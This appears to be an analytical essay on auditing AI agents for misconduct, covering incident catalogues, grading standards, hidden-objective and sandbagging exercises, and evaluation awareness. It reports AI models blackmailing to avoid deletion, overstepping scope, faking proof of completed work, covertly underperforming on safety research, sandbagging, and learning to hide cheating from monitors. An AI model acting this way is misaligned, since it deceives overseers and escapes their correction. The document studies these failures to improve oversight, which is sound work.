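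In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-thousand failure can be treated as three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. They needed as few as 200 tests per model, but they studied only excessively long and repetitive answers. They also used artificial prompts, and they caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

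OpenAI's method is closer to what an auditor of everyday activity needs. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the new replies. The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less frequent in 84% of the cases where its frequency later changed by at least half.

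The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

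Simulating agents is harder because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, using the original code and past records. An AI judge shown a real and a simulated run of OpenAI's coding agents mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

They also calculated that their audit of about 700,000 replies should find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in more than 0.00286% of them. This threshold is nearly seven times what the rule of three would give, because they required at least ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also assumed that the audit would recognise every kind that occurred at least ten times. The 40 acts in the invented case occur at a seventh of the threshold rate. A sample of 700,000 transcripts would contain about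 three of them, and an audit that needs ten examples to recognise something new could miss all three.

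## Judging activities that people might disapprove of

The sampling calculations assumed that a reader recognises every serious act in a transcript. That is realistic for a break-in at another company, but many unplanned acts are not clearly good or bad. Two careful readers can disagree about these, so the auditor's total depends on who reads the transcript. An auditor therefore needs a standard of disapproval, meaning a rule for deciding which acts count as misconduct.

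AI auditors have no standard as settled as the accounting rules that financial auditors can use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that someone could cleanly verify, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. An auditor has to choose among several possible standards, and that choice can change the verdict on the same act.

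### One act under six standards

Suppose a manager asks an agent to speed up a slow sales report. While looking for the cause of the delay, the agent reads another team's billing program and sees that the program charges some customers tax twice. Nobody asked the agent to touch billing, but its login lets it edit the program. The agent fixes the error, finishes the sales report and mentions the fix in its final message.

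The manager's instruction didn't mention billing, so the agent neither obeyed nor disobeyed it in a literal sense. Agents can also read instructions too literally. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The user's intent is a better guide than the exact words, but it doesn't help when the user intends harm. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mentions a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular runs such tests for AI developers and wanted to know how dangerous the model was, but in real life a model that helped would be doing what its user intended.

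One standard is whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope. The login allowed the edit, but a login is weak evidence of permission. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, agents inside AI companies often have access comparable to a human employee's. A better test is whether anyone responsible for the billing program had agreed to the change. Nobody had, so the agent exceeded its scope. Auditors can check this standard against records more easily than the others, but it doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from harmful ones.

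An auditor could judge the activity by the developer's own published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution covers a similar case, saying that a model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By that rule, the agent was right to mention the fault and probably should have stopped there. A developer can hardly object to an auditor applying its own rules. But the developer also writes those rules, and an auditor who used nothing else could never find that they were too weak.

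In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had not broken the main federal hacking law, because his job gave him access to the database. By the same reasoning, an employee who used a valid login to read the billing program would probably not be guilty of exceeding their access. But an activity can be legal and still be objectionable, and courts apply the law to people and companies, not to AI agents.

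**The interests of outsiders.** Customers benefit because they stop paying too much. An auditor who considers outsiders can catch harm that suits both the user and the developer. But the verdict may depend on luck. If another program had been compensating for the billing error, the correction could leave some customers paying too little now and facing an unexpected bill later, even though the agent would have done the same thing for the same reason.

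Asking what people would say if fully informed comes closest to the ordinary meaning of disapproval. The billing team might be grateful, or it might explain that it had frozen the program during a tax inspection and that any change now looks like tampering. People disagree, though, and knowing how things turned out affects their judgement. An auditor can reduce that effect by showing the program's owners the act and its context, and asking for their view before revealing the result. This takes time, so it suits a few difficult cases.

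Leaving the correction out of the closing message would change several of these verdicts.

| Standard | The agent reports the correction | The agent leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Unclear | Probably misconduct, since the manager wanted an accurate account of the work |
| Authorised scope | Outside it | Outside it |
| Developer's rules | Doubtful | Misconduct if the omission misleads the manager |
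| Law | Probably no offence | Probably no offence |
| Interests of outsiders | Helpful, as far as anyone knows | Helpful, but nobody knows to check for side effects |
| Fully informed people | Divided | Mostly disapproving |

Auditors can use the agent's authorised scope to identify the acts that need judging, then ask informed people how serious the difficult ones are. Auditors should report breaches of law and harm to outsiders separately, even when the developer's rules allowed the act. They should also score concealment separately, because concealing an act makes it harder to correct, whatever the agent's aim.

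The agent's motive should also have a separate entry, since motives are easy to misread. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses experiments in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Although this looks like self-preservation, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed anyone, so a reader who took those sentences as a statement of its motive would probably have been wrong.

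Irregular says that in its own incidents, models mostly believed they were in a simulation when they were acting on real systems. This mistake weakens the case for calling the models malicious, but the owners of those systems still suffer the same intrusion.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR has tried to judge real cases on a common scale. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected for its Frontier Risk Report, in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention.

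Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. Another 24 come from public documents that METR searched using an AI agent. METR believes most of these 24 happened during real use. Companies in the pilot shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR scores each case for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done, such as lying to users or discouraging them from looking into a false claim. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the act. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest it resists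 an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the cases within each tier. Seven of the 44 cases came from Anthropic's safety report on Opus 4.7, so the model was ranking some of its own conduct, although METR published its prompts and scores for anyone who wants to repeat the exercise.

Twenty-five of the cases, or 57%, involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. Secure AI Now gives the example of an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was finished.

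None of the agents in the catalogue took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR reasons that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and called on developers to protect their observation tools as security-critical infrastructure.

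The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating and, after a quick review, chose the 18 that seemed most interesting. The public cases are biased in a different way, since 21 of the 24 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta. Anthropic's models may misbehave more than other companies' models, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic publishes more detail, so ranking the companies by this list would penalise the one that disclosed the most.

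Estimating a rate requires a defined set of runs. Secure AI Now reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined coding agent sessions from the SWE-chat collection. In 1.9% of sessions, it found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, it found severe overselling, which means making work look more successful than it was. The SWE-chat figures can't be used to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the collection. They also depend on what the grader counted as severe.

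### How far graders agree

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined how clear developers' written rules are. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and gave these requests to twelve leading models. The models' answers differed significantly on over 70,000 of them.

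Three AI models graded whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. The graders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.42, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. They disagreed partly because some passages in the spec could be read in different ways and some principles contradicted each other. All five OpenAI models were also 5 to 13 times as likely to break the spec together on the requests that most divided the models.

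People also disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested AI models as judges of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, human judges agreed with one another on the better of two answers 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time. But picking the better answer is easier than deciding whether an agent exceeded its authority somewhere in a million-token transcript. Neither study had people apply a developer's rules to such a transcript, so an auditor should measure agreement on its own cases.

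The percentage of transcripts on which graders agree can be misleading. Suppose two graders each read 1,000 transcripts and flag 20, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 980 transcripts, or 98%, because nearly all the transcripts are plainly harmless. Yet each grader flags only half of the transcripts the other flagged, and their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.49. An auditor should report how often graders agree on the transcripts that at least one of them flagged, which in this case is one in three. It also helps if the graders are not all built on the same model, because any mistakes they share are counted as agreement.

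### Why the worst acts are the least likely to reach an auditor

Grading can only cover acts that someone has found and reported. An agent may hide an act if its training rewarded it for appearing to succeed. An engineer may not mention the act because reporting it would delay a project or raise awkward questions about how they set up the run. The developer may keep it private out of concern about customers, competitors or lawsuits. All three usually have more reason to hide a serious act than a minor one.

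Suppose agents commit 100 minor violations and 100 serious ones. At each of these three stages, half of the remaining minor violations and a quarter of the remaining serious ones get through. The auditor sees about 12 minor violations and one or two serious ones, so minor violations appear about eight times as common, although agents committed equal numbers of each.

Serious acts can be harder to hide when they have a victim who may notice them, as Hugging Face noticed the July attack in OpenAI's case. The auditor should worry most about serious acts that no outsider would notice, such as bad safety research, which a developer may rely on for months before anything goes wrong.

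In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of such a case. Researchers discovered the problem when they noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched programming tasks. It met about 16% of the hidden requirements when the work was described as improving AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that this was strategic. The model may simply have found the tasks dubious and not wanted to refuse openly. In most of the original sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag misalignment.

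Developers also choose what to publish. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors or safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed six in the preceding weeks. Many of the incidents came from internal safety tests and most had caused no known harm, so the gap doesn't prove a cover-up. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the six were typical. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reported that OpenAI itself said the six did not measure how often such behaviour occurs.

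### When penalties hide the conduct

Developers often respond to misconduct by training the model against it. As with an expected review, fewer flags afterward may mean only that the model has learned to hide what it does.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI produced this effect in a 2025 experiment. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Under strong penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

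It is hard to judge from flags alone whether a model's behaviour has improved. Mediafax reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about hiding errors appeared in 2.15% of the summaries that OpenAI monitored during its training, and similar notes appeared in 0.27% during Astra's. An auditor who had only these percentages would have reported an eightfold improvement, which may be real. But Astra also covertly did worse work on safety tasks, which Mowshowitz points out had not shown up in Sol, though nothing shows that one behaviour replaced the other.

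Repeated testing during training causes a related problem. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* discusses a system card whose developer ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model and used the results to guide training. Suppose a well-behaved model normally passes the tests 90% of the time and a badly behaved one 30%. A pass then triples the odds that the model is well behaved. If the developer keeps adjusting every model until it passes, both kinds pass and the result no longer distinguishes them.

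Training can also stop a model from showing a behaviour on the usual tests without eliminating the behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarises experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Three remedies, including extra training on good behaviour, suppressed this wider misbehaviour on the standard test, but it returned when the prompts resembled the original training data.

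### METR's proposal for finding suppressed evidence

In the alignment part of its 2026 proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, METR sets out how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. METR had earlier called for independent investigations and listed the access this work might need, The Decoder reported. Investigators would run the models themselves and use AI classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. For a more thorough investigation, they could have the developer remove some training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

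An auditor could begin with one kind of misconduct, such as claiming that a test passed when it never ran. The auditor would list the points in training where the developer penalised this, then give the same tasks to checkpoints from before and after each penalty. The auditor would check the outputs with the developer's monitor and with at least one detector that the developer had never used in training. If the monitor's flags fell by 90% and the other detector's flags fell by about as much, the misconduct probably declined. If the other detector's flags fell by only 20%, the penalties probably taught the model to avoid detection by the monitor.

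OpenAI says it already tracks misalignment flags through reinforcement learning, so half of this comparison may be available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses how much Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading, which could also be examined. The comparison can still fail if both detectors miss the same things. It is also expensive, and developers may have little reason to do it themselves. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that their alignment teams are already rushed and that misconduct users can't see in the finished model may not matter to the product.

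### Training models to report their own violations

A developer could also reward a model for honesty. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission could not reduce the reward for the answer.

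In tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure combines how often the model misbehaved with how often it then failed to confess. If it misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, but if it misbehaved in only 10%, it failed to confess 44%. An auditor should therefore ask what share of violations the model reported. Some of the missing confessions were probably due to confusion, since a model can't report a violation it doesn't recognise.

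In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit simple factual mistakes when asked. They then gave the models a hidden, harmful objective to pursue alongside an ordinary task, and told them not to get caught. When the researchers questioned the trained models to detect hidden objectives, the F1 score was 0.98. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Without the training, the models lied and the score was 0. However, the researchers had put the objective in the instructions, where the model could read it. A model that had picked up a bad tendency during training might not be able to describe it.

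Self-reports are most useful for deciding which transcripts to read. They could become less honest over time, because if the developer penalises the behaviour its models report, later models may learn to report less of it.

### Reporting without blame

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

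The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

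A similar scheme might have helped with the June alert at OpenAI. An employee who had misjudged what the agents were doing could have reported the mistake to an outside body without risking their job. But it is harder to keep someone anonymous in a team of six than among hundreds of thousands of pilots, because the details of a training run could identify them. The scheme also should not excuse a manager who orders staff to delete transcripts, or a company that delays telling victims about a break-in. Voluntary reports can't be used to estimate rates, for much the same reason that METR's catalogue can't.

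### Incident logs and staff interviews

Mandatory reporting can fill some of the gaps that volunteers leave. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of METR's 44 cases would probably fall below that threshold. A useful log would include lesser violations and near misses, so that a developer can't avoid an entry by deciding that an act wasn't serious enough.

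Each log entry should record when the act happened and when someone found it. In one of OpenAI's six cases, a model inserted instructions into its own work summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI found them on 9 August, according to Mediafax. If discovery often takes three weeks, auditors can't conclude from an empty log for the past month that nothing happened.

Auditors can check a log against their own sample of transcripts. If they find ten acts that belong in the log and only four are there, the log probably captures between 17% and 69% of such acts. This estimate is imprecise, but it would show that the log is incomplete. The developer should not reward teams for short logs, since that would encourage them to leave things out.

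Interviews can reveal things that staff never logged, but not acts that nobody noticed. Staff also need protection, as the October dismissals at OpenAI showed. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks to one may depend on the developer's goodwill. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing whom to interview and asking many people the same questions, so that no one stands out.

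Rules alone may not be enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, has urged people to look at company culture as well as rules and laws. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to game a rule will find a way. That seems true of reporting in particular, because an engineer who wants to keep quiet can usually find a reason why an incident didn't count.

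### Separating the people who find misconduct from those who punish it

NASA collects reports from pilots but can't suspend their licences. An AI developer could copy this by having one team look for incidents and another decide what happens to the staff involved. The team looking for incidents also shouldn't answer to whoever is responsible for the release date.

The same separation can help with models. A developer can keep some of its monitors out of training, so that models get no practice at satisfying them. But if the developer finds misconduct with one of these monitors, it has to either leave the misconduct uncorrected for a while or train against it and lose an independent check.

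Sometimes it can avoid this choice by removing the reason for the misconduct. In one of OpenAI's six cases, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public website. Mediafax reports that OpenAI repaired the faulty file system and later switched off live internet access during training.

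## Testing for conduct that has not yet appeared

An activity record can't show what a model would do in a situation it hasn't encountered. For example, a model that has never had the chance to steal a password will have no password theft on its record. Auditors therefore also test how the model behaves in situations they design.

### How auditors probe a model

Auditors often start by building a situation in which the unwanted conduct would benefit the system. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a vulnerable piece of the surrounding infrastructure that also held a flag. An agent stuck on its real target could get the flag by breaking into the honeypot, which it had no permission to touch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest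 reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

That zero is weak evidence about other settings. The same document reports that AISI built simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise, for example by inventing people to win the trust of a software project's maintainers. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. An auditor who had run only the honeypot test would have reported that Astra left forbidden targets alone.

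Designed situations also reveal only the conduct that somebody thought to test for. To search more widely, auditors use auditing agents, which are AI systems that question and test another model with little human help. Petri, an open-source auditing agent from Anthropic, takes a short description of a scenario, simulates the user and the tools, and scores the resulting conversation for anything alarming or odd. OpenAI gives its own auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

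Auditors with access to the training data can also search it for anything that would have taught or rewarded the conduct. This works even if the model behaves perfectly whenever anyone is watching, because the model can't change its training data. But a tendency can develop from thousands of small rewards, with no single document for a search to find.

When auditors find suspicious behavior, they investigate it by changing one detail of the test at a time. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times on Astra with instructions explaining that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. At the original rate, about 34 of these runs should have contained false labels, but none did. Random carelessness would probably have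 continued whatever the instructions said, so Astra seems to have been responding to what it thought the labels were for.

### The hidden-objective exercise of 2025

Auditors can't tell from their results how much they missed, however thorough their probing. To measure auditors' recall, the share of flaws they find, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

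Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They trained it on invented documents describing several dozen of these errors, such as a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned to do whatever would get high scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained it to keep this objective secret.

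Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the exercise can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but the result is what one would expect if access matters a great deal.

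Unlike people, AI agents can repeat an exercise like this without remembering the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described agents that attempted the same challenge. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success again depended partly on searching the training data. But Anthropic had used the same flawed model while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

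Anthropic also tested agents on other planted behaviours. One agent held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found 7 of the 10 behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Another agent built tests for a behaviour that someone had already named. In 88% of attempts, its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Auditors evidently find it much easier to confirm a behaviour they already suspect than to work out which behaviour to suspect.

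### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour to models by training them either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

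The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus writing the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
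| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods all used another AI model to write a wide range of inputs. Without that help, they did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often left a good tool unused, and it never tried the raw-text method in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. For example, models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

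One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. An agent limited to chat rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

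The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training, the agent succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor doesn't know which of these groups a real model resembles, so the range is more useful than the overall average. These figures date from February 2026. An agent running on a newer model would probably find more, although newer models may also be better at hiding things.

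### Models that hide their ability

A model that deliberately does worse on a test than it could is sandbagging. An auditor who misses this might report that a model can't help build a weapon when it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise at AISI in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. Two of the five did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, so the organisers could use it to prove that those models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

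Given 160 person-hours, the blue team correctly classified one of five models. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Taylor and colleagues had too few models and only one team of auditors, so they give no detection rate for each method, but some methods clearly did better than others. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. Detectors based on a model's internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

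The best method was to train the model briefly on a single correct answer to one of the test's questions, which restored every sandbagger's full performance. This sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter to an auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, since the auditor can train the model first and then measure what it can do.

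The three honest models also make this exercise more realistic than AuditBench in one respect. Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, so the agent was not penalized for making nine wrong accusations along with a right one. A real auditor who did that would soon lose the developer's attention.

### From planted flaws to real ones

These exercises measure what share of deliberately installed flaws an audit finds. Flaws that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while a tendency that emerges without such training may be spread more widely. But flaws that arise during ordinary training could also be easier to find. AISI's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it, whereas a model that sandbagged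 without being trained to might reveal this in its chain of thought. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Auditors of real models also tend to have less time. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days in all. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with the same model, although 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

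A developer could make these exercises more relevant by planting flaws in copies of the model about to be audited. It could mix these with unaltered copies and give them all to the auditor under the usual time limit. This would measure what share of the planted flaws that auditor finds in that model and how often it raises false alarms, though it still wouldn't show whether the planted flaws resemble natural ones.

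### Evaluation awareness

Probing also assumes that a model behaves under test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. The latest figures on evaluation awareness come from several kinds of measurement.

| Model | Setting | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
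| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Six OpenAI models | OpenAI's test of respect for warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six | Comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | 43% |

Anthropic's figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's and Apollo's, which count cases in which the model mentions a test in its reasoning. Anthropic examines the model's internal activity and counts only the transcripts in which awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report how awareness changed the model's choices or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audits make Mythos 5.2 look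 safer or more dangerous than it is.

Awareness is rising in both companies' models. The equivalent figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Counts based on the chain of thought probably miss some of it, since Anthropic found in June that its Mythos 5 model didn't always put its awareness into words.

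In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models treated warnings, such as a message denying access to a file, in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. One might expect the opposite, that models would behave better when they know that someone is testing them.

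The test may have exaggerated the problem because models guessed its purpose wrongly. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings passed 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in the material passed only 22.8% of the time. The second group presumably treated the warning itself as the trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the tests with real cases. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still be used to rank models.

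In an experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, awareness of being tested had the more familiar effect of reducing misconduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same sentence reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, reports this comparison for only one environment and calls the results very tentative. Still, such a large change between two versions of a model means that auditors can't measure the effect of awareness once and apply the same correction to later models.

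### Attempts to correct for awareness

Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real instructions, tools and code. They showed an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the audit for real use 4.6% of the time before the change and 32.8% after it, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its programming tasks about as often as before. That could mean that awareness of being tested hadn't been affecting its behaviour, or that the tests still weren't realistic enough to change it.

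Realistic details help less when the situation is implausible. In a scenario where a model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, using real materials alone left the judge's error rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and combining the rewrite with real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also more suspicious of real conversations when they were harmful or strange. A model that encounters a dangerous opportunity in real life may therefore also think it is in a test, as Irregular's models did when they attacked real systems. Its behavior in tests may then be a better guide to its real conduct than one would expect.

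OpenAI instead replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison, excluding tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion can't remove runs in which a model noticed the test and didn't mention it.

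Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic tried this on that model, some kinds of misconduct increased modestly, mainly compliance with harmful instructions. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse than its test results suggested. Or it may spot misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, in which case the suppression made it worse at spotting misuse. Mowshowitz points out that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right.

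### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can produce plenty of misconduct and still be hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

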